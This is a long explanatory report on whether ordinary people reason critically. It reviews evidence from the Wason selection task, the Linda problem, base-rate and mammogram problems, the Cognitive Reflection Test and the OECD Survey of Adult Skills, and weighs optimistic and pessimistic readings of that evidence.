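# Can Most People Think Critically? The Evidence on Lay Reasoning, Bias and Persuasion

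## What critical thinking is and what would count as lacking it

Lay reasoning is reasoning by people without special training in logic, statistics or the subject at hand. Psychologists have run experiments on it for about sixty years and still disagree about how good it is. In a puzzle called the selection task, people must say which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other". *Rationality and Psychology* (Samuels and Stich, 2004) reports that about 25 per cent of college students answer correctly. People do much better at judging whether news headlines are accurate. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments from 40 countries and found that, among participants with individual data, about four in five rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones.

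Writers tend to conclude that the public is easy to mislead if they start from the card puzzle, and that ordinary judgement is sound if they start from the headlines. Both results can be correct because the puzzle and the headlines measure different things.

### Skill and disposition

Critical thinking means assessing reasons and evidence well before accepting or rejecting a claim, and being disposed to do so. Scholars have offered more than a dozen other definitions. *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (Ennis, 2011) defines it as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry, the various definitions share one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. Educators use the term when thinkers are making up their minds about something, are trying to meet the standards of accuracy that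 suit the task, and meet them "to some threshold level". So critical thinking does not require perfection, but someone has to decide where the threshold is.

Critical thinking takes the right disposition as well as skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who habitually jumps to conclusions fails to think critically even with all the necessary skills. The disposition can vary by subject, so someone may be open-minded about science and closed-minded about religion. Skill also varies by task. *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* (Dawes, 2000) describes people as poor at working out conclusions for themselves but rather impressive at telling rational conclusions from irrational ones when someone else puts them forward. If that is right, a test that makes people produce the answer will underrate their ability to judge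 other people's answers.

The question of whether people can think critically combines three others: whether they can reason well when they try, whether they do so unprompted, and whether other people can lead them to false beliefs. Answering one does not answer the others. An accountant may find the flaws in a bad argument at work, then pass on a false rumour that evening without thinking about it. Someone who cannot follow a statistical argument may still be hard to fool because they distrust the stranger making it. A careful reasoner can still reach a false conclusion by starting from a mistake in a newspaper they trust.

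The headline experiments mainly test ability. Pfänder and Altay concede that asking people to rate accuracy may make them pay attention to it, and that the same people may be less discerning when they scroll through social media. They add that people may also protect themselves there by keeping to reputable sources, so that they rarely have to detect a false story on the spot.

Poor scores on reasoning puzzles are not enough to show that whoever controls the messages can control what the public believes. Many writers draw that conclusion directly from the scores, an inference this report calls the manipulability argument. The argument also needs premises about whom people trust and what else they hear, which the puzzles do not test. To find out whether messages change minds, researchers have to test the messages themselves. In a survey experiment, they pay respondents, randomly assign them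 to a message or conversation, and question them afterwards. This estimates the effect on people who attend to the message. In a field experiment, they randomise messages among people in ordinary life, who may ignore the message or never see it, so the result estimates the effect of sending it.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Gullibility, or accepting claims too readily whatever the quality of the evidence, gets most of the attention, but people can also be too reluctant to accept claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts neither instant acceptance of an idea nor endless suspension of judgement in the face of strong evidence as critical thinking. Someone who believes nothing in the newspaper, for example, rejects the true stories along with the false ones.

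Suppose that four readers each judge ten headlines, of which five are true and five false.

| Reader | Accepts, of 5 true headlines | Accepts, of 5 false headlines | Correct answers, of 10 | Discernment | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 points | 100 points towards credulity |
| Doubts everything | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 points | 100 points towards scepticism |
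| Trusting | 5 | 2 | 8 | 60 points | 40 points towards credulity |
| Wary | 3 | 0 | 8 | 60 points | 40 points towards scepticism |

Discernment is the extent to which a person rates true items as more accurate than false ones. Here it is the percentage of true headlines that the reader accepts minus the percentage of false ones. The wary reader accepts 60 per cent of the true headlines and none of the false, so their discernment is 60 points. Response bias is a general lean towards calling items true or false. Pfänder and Altay measure it by subtracting the error on false items from the error on true items. The wary reader rejects 40 per cent of the true headlines and accepts none of the false ones, so they lean 40 points towards scepticism. The trusting reader has the same discernment but leans 40 points towards belief.

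The number of correct answers does not show any of this. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* that two people can get the same score although one believes everything and the other nothing. A test with only false headlines would be worse, since a reader who doubts everything would get full marks. Researchers have been misled this way. Gehle and colleagues cite a reanalysis of online games meant to train people to resist disinformation. Players believed less false news afterwards because they had become more likely to answer "disinformation", but they were no better at telling false news from true.

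The table gives its results in percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages: a rise from 40 to 43 per cent is a rise of three points. That unit fails when one study asks for a yes or no and another for a rating from 1 to 7. Researchers then divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores in the sample spread. One such measure is Cohen's *d*, which for headline ratings is

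$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{x}_{\text{false}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad SD_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{SD_{\text{true}}^2 + SD_{\text{false}}^2}{2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ stands for the average rating. If true headlines average 3.0 on a four-point scale, false ones average 2.2, and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, then *d* is 1. With bell-shaped scores, this puts the average rating of a true headline above about 84 per cent of the ratings of false ones. Because the spread is in the denominator, the same raw difference gives a bigger *d* in a sample where everyone answers much alike.

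### What "most people" means

An average cannot show what most people can do. If a hundred readers have a mean discernment score of 30 points, all of them could have scored 30, or thirty could have scored 100 and the rest zero, in which case most of the group cannot tell true headlines from false at all. A claim about most people requires the distribution of scores and a threshold for passing.

Pfänder and Altay give such a distribution for some 42,000 participants. Discernment was above zero for 79.92 per cent of them, exactly zero for 7.72 per cent and below zero for 12.36 per cent. But zero is a lenient threshold. A reader who judged ten true and ten false headlines by tossing a coin would score above zero about 41 per cent of the time, so some of those who passed were probably lucky, and any stricter threshold would shrink the majority. The selection task has a strict threshold, since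 only one exact choice of cards counts as correct. The choice of threshold therefore explains part of the difference between findings that most people fail and findings that most people succeed.

### Whether experiments can show that people are irrational

Researchers need a normative standard to judge whether an answer is right or wrong. This standard is a rule, such as a law of logic or probability. For instance, the laws of probability imply that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone, so a person who ranks the combination higher has made a mistake. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a normative standard, rather than a random error.

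*Enhancing Rationality* (Battersby, 2016) argues that the standard for judging people's reasoning needs a defence. Battersby accepts the laws of probability but objects to a rule that psychologists borrowed from economics, that a rational person always takes the gamble with the best long-run return. Most people prefer a sure sum to a risky bet that would pay somewhat more on average. Researchers have listed this preference as a bias, but Battersby thinks it is often quite reasonable.

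Even with an agreed standard, a wrong answer can have more than one cause. Competence is what a person is able to do, and performance is what the person does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction for language, and Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) explain in *Reason and Rationality* how it applies to reasoning. Their example is the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing", which English grammar arguably permits but speakers reject because short-term memory cannot cope with clauses nested so deeply. Those speakers know the grammar but make a performance error in applying it. Reasoners may likewise have a sound rule but misapply it because they are tired or distracted. A competence error is more serious, because the person follows their own rules correctly but the rules are bad.

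The pessimistic view of lay reasoning is that people make competence errors. It grew out of the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. They proposed that people judge probabilities by heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but sometimes produce large, predictable mistakes. Other psychologists went further, writing that people "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks". Samuels and colleagues doubt that Kahneman and Tversky would have endorsed such a bleak reading. In a passage Battersby quotes, Kahneman later complained about hearing that the work proved human choices irrational. He thought it showed only that economists' model of a rational agent describes people badly.

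In 1981 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could establish the pessimistic view. *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2008, a reprint of the 1981 paper) begins with the observation that the students who fail the laboratory problems later staff "the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation". Cohen's main argument is that a rule of reasoning can be justified only by its fit with people's intuitions about particular inferences. A logician gathers those intuitions, tolerates some exceptions, and looks for the simplest principles that capture the rest. A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence must start from the same intuitions and tidy them up in the same way, and so will arrive at the same principles. Cohen concluded that the competence of normal adults matches the normative standard and that their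 many mistakes are all errors of performance.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, challenged the assumption that everyone has the same reasoning competence. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and people may likewise have different rules for reasoning. If they do, Cohen's method produces several standards and no way to choose between them. If each person's rules were right for that person, a stupid inference would be correct whenever it followed that person's stupid rules. Adopting the majority's rules would also endorse mistakes, since most people probably overlook regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Stich would rely on the judgement of experts on reasoning instead.

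Stich has the stronger argument in this exchange, but Cohen is right that a wrong answer does not by itself show whether competence or performance was at fault. How people respond to correction is more informative. Battersby reports that participants in the probability experiments understood why they had been wrong once they saw the relevant calculation. They had made a real mistake, but they could also recognise the right rule when shown it, much as Dawes would predict. A voter who regularly misreads statistics ends up with a false belief either way, but the distinction affects the remedy. More time or a clearer presentation may cure a performance error, while a competence error calls for teaching.

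Samuels and Stich defend a middle position between the pessimists and a group of evolutionary psychologists, who hold that natural selection equipped the mind to reason well about problems our ancestors faced. The pessimists' moderate claim, that people's judgements regularly break the appropriate rules on many problems, is compatible with the evolutionary psychologists' moderate claim that on many other problems they do not. The selection task illustrates both, since about 75 per cent of students solve it when the rule concerns the legal drinking age. Samuels and Stich reject the extreme claims that untrained people have only faulty heuristics and that untrained people's reasoning needs no correction.

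Samuels and Stich explain the mixture with dual-process theories, which propose that people have a fast, automatic kind of thinking and a slower, more effortful kind that follows explicit rules. Everyone has the fast kind, and it works well on many familiar problems. The slow kind depends more on education and varies from person to person. The psychologist Keith Stanovich found that the minority who give the textbook answers to these puzzles tend to score higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Samuels and Stich conclude that most untutored people cannot handle a wide range of problems that matter in a technological society, and that better teaching could change this.

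Their middle position is hard to fault, but "many problems" on each side is not a proportion. By their own account, the heuristics-and-biases researchers concentrated on problems that people get wrong and the evolutionary psychologists on problems that people get right. Neither group sampled the judgements people make in an ordinary week, so a failure rate on their puzzles does not estimate how often people reason badly in daily life.

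## Logic and probability problems solved alone

Much of the case that people reason badly rests on four problems: Wason's selection task, the story of Linda the bank teller, questions about medical tests, and a three-question quiz called the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants work alone, and the researcher decides beforehand which answer is right. Most people fail each problem in its standard form. Some errors become much rarer when researchers reword the question, but others persist even when researchers reword it or pay participants, and many participants still make them after seeing the correct argument.

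### The selection task

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced this four-card puzzle in 1966. In a common version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule to check is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The right cards to turn over are A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and the A could have an odd number on its back, while the 7 could have a vowel. The K is irrelevant because the rule doesn't apply to consonants. Many people want to turn over the 2, but it can't break the rule, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant with an even number.

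In the earliest studies, only 4 per cent of participants chose A and 7, while 46 per cent chose A and 2, and 33 per cent chose A alone (Oaksford and Chater, 1994, *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*). *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments from the following half-century. It distinguished abstract rules like the one about vowels, everyday rules such as one about how someone travels to different places, and rules about what people may do, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The table gives the percentage making each of the four most common choices, translated into the cards above.

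| Choice | Abstract rule (104 experiments) | Everyday rule (44) | Permission rule (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| A and 2 | 39 | 37 | 19 |
| A, 2 and 7 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| A and 7 (correct) | 19 | 29 | 64 |

These figures overstate how well participants did, because they leave out everyone who chose one of the other twelve combinations. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues analyse in full, 138 of the 351 participants chose one of those twelve. The correct combination made up about 9 per cent of the answers that fell into the four common combinations, but only about 6 per cent of all answers.

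One charitable explanation is that people hear "if" as "if and only if". A parent who says "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five pounds" usually also means that the child gets nothing otherwise. Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, in *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning*, found many people reasoning this way across 39 experiments. They excluded the few participants who failed to draw the easiest inference, such as concluding "he has a fever" from "if he has measles, he has a fever" and "he has measles". Of the rest, 42 per cent also drew three further conclusions, two of which are valid only if fever never occurs without measles. Just 18 per cent drew the two valid inferences and no others. But this reading does not justify the usual answer to the card problem. Someone who took the rule to mean "if and only if" would need to turn over all four cards, and only 19 of the 351 participants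 in the experiment above did.

The improvement with permission rules is harder to dismiss. When people are asked to enforce a minimum drinking age and shown a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's glass. Evolutionary psychologists have explained this success by a specialised mental mechanism, or module, for catching cheats. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012) set out the reasoning in *Rethinking Rationality*: our ancestors depended on exchanging help, so natural selection would have favoured people who noticed when someone took a benefit without giving anything in return. On this view, people do well at versions of the task that resemble such an exchange.

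But the permission version also changes the question. Participants have to find out whether the vowel rule is true, whereas they only have to look for people breaking the drinking rule, which stays in force even if every teenager in the bar breaks it. People may do better because the instructions now point them towards violations. *A cheater-detection module?* therefore concludes that the selection task provides no direct evidence for such a module, although it accepts that other arguments for one are plausible. People also do well when breaking the rule isn't cheating, as with safety rules such as wearing gloves to clean up spilt blood.

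Whatever the mechanism, people can look for counterexamples when the task is about whether someone has broken the rule. They can also learn to do so during the experiment. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises the full version of the meta-analysis, which includes a variant where participants choose repeatedly and see the result each time. They first chose cards that would fit the rule, then switched to cards that could refute it. Psychologists still disagree about why they begin that way. Ragni and colleagues counted 15 theories and claimed to have eliminated nearly all of them. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reports an objection from Kellen and Klauer, who found that the winning model often fails to account for the data and thought the field was still far from narrowing down its theories.

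Oaksford and Chater defend the people who choose A and 2. They argue that Wason scored the task by an outdated philosophy of science, Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a general law but never support it. They say a sensible enquirer looks wherever the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty most. In their example, someone testing the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick meets four people: one who has eaten tripe, one who has not, one who feels sick and one who feels well. By Popper's standard, the enquirer should question the tripe eater and the person who feels well. But hardly anyone eats tripe, so the person who feels well will almost certainly not have eaten any, and learning this reduces the enquirer's uncertainty very little.

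Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits:

$$I = -\sum_i P(H_i)\,\log_2 P(H_i)$$

where $P(H_i)$ is the probability of each hypothesis. With two equally likely hypotheses $I$ is 1, and with certainty it is 0. The value of questioning someone is the amount by which $I$ should fall, averaged over the answers the person might give. For an illustration, let the two hypotheses be that tripe always causes sickness and that it has nothing to do with sickness, and start with even odds. Suppose too that one person in ten eats tripe and one in ten of the others feels sick anyway.

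If tripe causes sickness, then of every 100 people, all 10 tripe eaters are sick and so are 9 of the other 90. The chance that a sick person ate tripe is therefore 53 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if tripe and sickness are unrelated. Learning that a sick person ate tripe raises the probability that tripe causes sickness from 50 to 84 per cent, and learning that they did not lowers it to 34 per cent. Learning that a well person ate tripe would refute the hypothesis, but the chance of that is only 5 per cent. If the well person did not eat tripe, the probability rises from 50 to 53 per cent.

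| Person questioned | Expected gain if 1 in 10 eats tripe (bits) | Expected gain if half eat tripe (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe (like the A) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Feels sick (like the 2) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Feels well (like the 7) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Ate no tripe (like the K) | 0 | 0 |

If few people eat tripe, the two most useful people to question correspond to A and 2, the most popular choice in the experiments, but if many do, the logician's choice is better. Oaksford and Chater argue that people usually form causal hypotheses about rare things, so the popular choice reflects a habit that works in ordinary life.

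This explains well why someone might have the habit, but it is less convincing as a defence of the answer. The instructions, as Ragni and colleagues describe them, ask whether the rule holds for the four cards on the table, so how often vowels turn up elsewhere is irrelevant. Participants who turn over the 2 are probably applying a reasonable strategy to a question it does not fit. That is still a mistake, but a much less worrying one than having no idea how to test a claim.

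### Linda the bank teller

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

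The shorter statement must be at least as probable as the longer one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89 per cent of students with no background in statistics ranked the longer statement higher, an error called the conjunction fallacy. So did 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students at Stanford's business school who had taken advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it matches a stereotype. They had written the sketch of Linda to sound like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so adding feminism made the statement fit the sketch better.

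They had expected people to notice the problem once the two statements appeared side by side. When that did not happen, they tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations".

| Version | Participants | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 students | 89% |
| Pick the more probable of two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
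| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the plain one | 75 students | 57% |
| Pick one statement to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

One objection is that people infer more than the statements say. Next to a statement about a feminist bank teller, "Linda is a bank teller" can sound like "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, quote the economist Colin Camerer making this point. On that reading, neither statement includes the other, so it is not a mistake to rate the feminist bank teller as more likely. The error rate fell from over 80 per cent to 57 per cent when the researchers spelt out "whether or not", which is consistent with some participants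 having read the statement this way, though more than half still got it wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman also found the error where this excuse does not apply. They asked 103 doctors to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91 per cent of the answers ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The instructions mentioned that a patient could have more than one symptom, and 60 of the 62 doctors asked about this said they had not taken the single symptom to be the only one. In another test, 72 per cent of participants thought the tennis champion Björn Borg more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. A separate group sorted possible match results under the same descriptions and showed almost no confusion about what they meant.

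Other critics blame the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can mean something like "plausible". But the bet doesn't use that word, and 56 per cent still chose wrongly. In a version with dice, 65 per cent of the students playing for real money chose a longer sequence of rolls over a shorter one contained within it, even though the longer sequence could not come up unless the shorter one did too.

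People do not always recognise good reasoning when they see it. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer to the Linda problem. One argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. About 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. This is at least one clear exception to Dawes's contrast between people's poor production of good reasoning and their impressive recognition of it. In interviews, students usually accepted the rule behind the first argument but did not see that it settled the question. One said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

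Later experiments have found lower error rates. Charness and colleagues gave students in California the choice between two statements, and 58 per cent made the error. Offering $4 for the right answer cut this to 33 per cent. Removing the word "single" from the description brought it down to 36 per cent without payment and 28 per cent with it. Students who could talk it over with two others did better still. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy should not worry economists, since people making important decisions have money at stake and can ask for advice. That may be true of buying a house, but it is less reassuring about political opinions, where a mistaken voter loses no money. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet recount that Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people, shortly after Ronald Reagan's election, what the new president would do. Sixty-eight per cent thought he was more likely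 to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local government than to support unwed mothers.

Asking for numbers of people also sometimes helps. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites a 1988 experiment in which only 22 per cent of participants made the error when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each description. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result from 1,032 Americans who each saw only one version of the question. Those asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers guessed 10 on average, while those asked how many were "bank tellers and feminists" guessed 19. Changing "and" to "and are" made no difference. The effect did not appear with a second character, a rebellious artistic type called James who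 might be a Republican.

In one design, participants write down both numbers, so they can see that they have given the smaller group the larger number, and most correct themselves. In the other, participants see only one description, so they have nothing to compare it with, and the extra detail makes Linda easier to imagine. The second design is closer to daily life, where people usually hear one version of a story at a time.

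### Base rates and medical tests

A base rate is how common something is in general. In a 1973 experiment that Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet describe, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The two groups gave nearly the same probabilities that a given person was an engineer, though their answers should have been quite different. With no description of the person, they used the base rates correctly and answered 30 and 70 per cent. But they ignored the base rates once they had a description, even an uninformative one. For a man whose description contained no clue to his job, both groups' median answer was 50 per cent.

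Medical tests bring out the same neglect with more at stake. Suppose that 1 per cent of women who attend routine breast screening have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of the women without it. If a woman tests positive, what is the probability that she has cancer? Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

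$$P(\text{cancer} \mid +) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.096 \times 0.99} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8 per cent. The top line is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the bottom line adds the much larger share who test positive without it. People who neglect the base rate tend to give an answer near 80 per cent, since the test detects 80 per cent of cancers.

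*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents the same problem in natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. So 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them, again about 8 per cent, have cancer. The reader no longer has to multiply by the base rate, because the counts already include it.

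Natural frequency formats raise the number of correct answers considerably, but most participants still get the problems wrong. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report from the published version of that meta-analysis that, on average, 4 per cent of participants solved the problems with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies.

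Natural frequencies are central to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's criticism of the pessimists. His paper *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that the mind handles information well as a running count of cases, the form in which people used to meet it, and that percentages are a recent invention that hides the structure of the problem. It cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21 per cent worked out what a positive mammogram meant when given probabilities, and 87 per cent could do so after learning to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies. Gigerenzer concludes that the evidence does not support the claim that people generally fail to reason as Bayes' theorem requires.

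Gigerenzer is right that failing a problem stated in percentages is poor evidence that people can't reason about probability, but his conclusion is too strong because natural frequencies lead, on average, to a correct answer for a quarter of people without training. Some groups have done better. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* puts the success rate in his 1995 experiments with Ulrich Hoffrage at around 50 per cent. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that 45 per cent of medical students' answers were correct with frequencies and 7 per cent without. Skill with numbers explains at least part of the difference in success rates. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already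 good with numbers.

Weber and colleagues studied how people go wrong by asking 180 students, most of them training to teach mathematics, to write out their calculations for two problems. When given natural frequencies, 49 per cent converted them back into probabilities and tried to apply the harder formula. Only 9 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 61 per cent of the answers from students who kept the frequencies. The students chose their own method, so part of the difference may reflect differences between the students who chose each one. Even so, many of them passed over an easier method for the one they had learnt at school. Some of what looks like a limit of the human mind probably results from how schools teach probability.

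Changing how a problem is presented can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a diagram that split the group into branches raised the share of correct answers from 42 to 60 per cent. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports five experiments in which people did substantially better when they could handle and rearrange the information, whatever its format, so pencil-and-paper questions may understate how well people can reason.

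### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Shane Frederick published this test in 2005 in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. It has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the participant must find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

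In another question, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the last question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covered half the lake on day 47, although many people halve the number of days and say 24.

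Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American university students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three. A third scored zero, and 17 per cent answered all three correctly. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18, while those at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57. Students are better educated than the population as a whole, so the public would probably do worse.

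Researchers usually interpret the test as a measure of whether people stop to check their first thought. Frederick had some evidence for this. People did better on a similar question in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same and the numbers are more awkward, but no answer comes to mind immediately, so people have to work it out. He also asked participants what percentage of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had wrongly answered 10 cents thought it was easier, guessing 92 per cent, while those who had answered correctly guessed 62 per cent.

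However, a person who stops to check still needs the arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection vs. Calculation in Decision Making*, tried to separate checking from numerical skill by comparing how often people avoided the tempting answer with how often they then found the right one. Numerical skill explained why high scorers made better financial and other decisions, and the tendency to avoid the tempting answer explained nothing further. A low score on the Cognitive Reflection Test may therefore come from weak mathematics as much as from thoughtlessness, and it would be a mistake to treat the test as a measure of how critically people think about politics or the news.

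Checking an answer is not always enough to correct it. In *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) report 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem with more than 70,000 participants. They tried many ways of getting people to reconsider, but participants often kept the wrong answer. Many did so even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

A lack of ability alone does not explain errors like these. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and Richard West tested whether more able people avoid them, mostly by comparing students' performance with their SAT scores. Students with higher scores did better at the abstract selection task and at judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was unbelievable. But they were no less prone to many other biases, including the Linda effect, base-rate neglect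 and the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it.

Whether ability makes a difference depends a lot on how researchers set the problem. In many of the tasks where it made none, different students saw different versions, so nobody had any sign that a rule of probability was at stake. When one person sees both statements about Linda, they can compare them, and ability and training can help. This fits the lower error rate among Tversky and Kahneman's graduate students. Stanovich and West argue that a person must know the relevant rule, notice that the situation calls for it, and then hold back the intuitive answer for long enough to apply it. High ability mostly helps after the person has noticed, so clever people who don't notice make the same mistake as everyone else.

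### From puzzles to everyday judgement

Researchers designed most of these problems so that the intuitive answer would be wrong, though in ordinary life it is usually right. Tversky and Kahneman observe that common things tend to be representative. For example, a typical summer day is warm and sunny, and most summer days are. Someone who judges by resemblance will be right most of the time but will fail on cases like Linda, which was designed to be an exception.

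Rewording these problems helps to show that the original questions were a poor test of competence for many of the people who failed them. Most people who miss the 7 in the abstract selection task can find the equivalent card when the rule concerns under-age drinking, so they can look for violations. Some of those who fail the Linda problem had taken "bank teller" to exclude feminists. Some of those who fail the mammogram question can solve it when the figures are given as counts.

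But many people still fail in each case. Giving the selection task an everyday subject raises correct choices only from 19 to 29 per cent, so familiarity alone does not explain the success with permission rules. More than half of the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment failed the Linda problem even with the ambiguity removed, and doctors made the same error about the symptoms of patients in written case descriptions. Three-quarters of people fail the medical problems even in the easier format. These errors are too common and too regular to be slips, and an optimistic account of lay reasoning has to allow for them. Performance could still improve with effort or help. In one of Marshall and Meins's experiments, thinking aloud reduced adults' conjunction errors in judgements about people, though not about draws of coloured poker chips.

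Errors that better wording would remove can still do harm, because patients, doctors and jurors have to deal with the wording they are given. Weber and colleagues point out that doctors and judges usually receive statistics as probabilities, the format in which hardly anyone gets the answer right. People may also not realise that they have misunderstood. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody could interpret a result given in percentages, while almost 30 per cent could when it was given in natural frequencies, yet the two groups rated the information as equally useful. Patients who don't realise that they have misunderstood a result won't know to ask their doctor to explain it again.

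## Tests and interviews across whole populations

Most of the people who tried the puzzles about cards, Linda and mammograms were students or paid volunteers. To learn about the public, researchers need samples that include older people, people who left school early and people who would not sign up for a psychology experiment. In the broadest samples, most adults cope with simple, well-organised problems, but only a minority do well when they have to weigh several pieces of information against each other.

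### The OECD Survey of Adult Skills

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the largest test of adults' reasoning skills. Andreas Schleicher, its director for education, reports that the 2023 round tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, representing a population of 673 million. According to *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, a trained interviewer first asks each person about their background, and the person then works alone on a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving.

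The problem-solving test covers situations where the method is not obvious and circumstances may change. In a sample task from the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, people use an interactive map to plan how to drive a child to school on time, stop for groceries and get home by a deadline. They then have to find another route when obstacles appear.

The shares in the table are averages across the participating OECD countries and come from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The tasks come from its *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*.

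| Level | Share of adults | Example of a task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 7.7% | Return an online purchase by tapping a tab marked "Returns" and then a button |
| 1 | 21.5% | Load three packages onto a truck, given the order of delivery |
| 2 | 38.5% | Find which of four journeys meets a list of requirements |
| 3 | 27.3% | Find the best mix of three fertilisers by trying out combinations, after a new fertiliser becomes available |
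| 4 | 5.0% | Steer a boat to a harbour past islands and through changing winds, seeing only part of the route at a time |

The levels describe how often people succeed, so someone at Level 2 will sometimes solve a Level 3 problem. A person with 250 points, almost exactly the average, has an 89 per cent chance of solving a typical Level 1 problem, 66 per cent at Level 2 and 39 per cent at Level 3.

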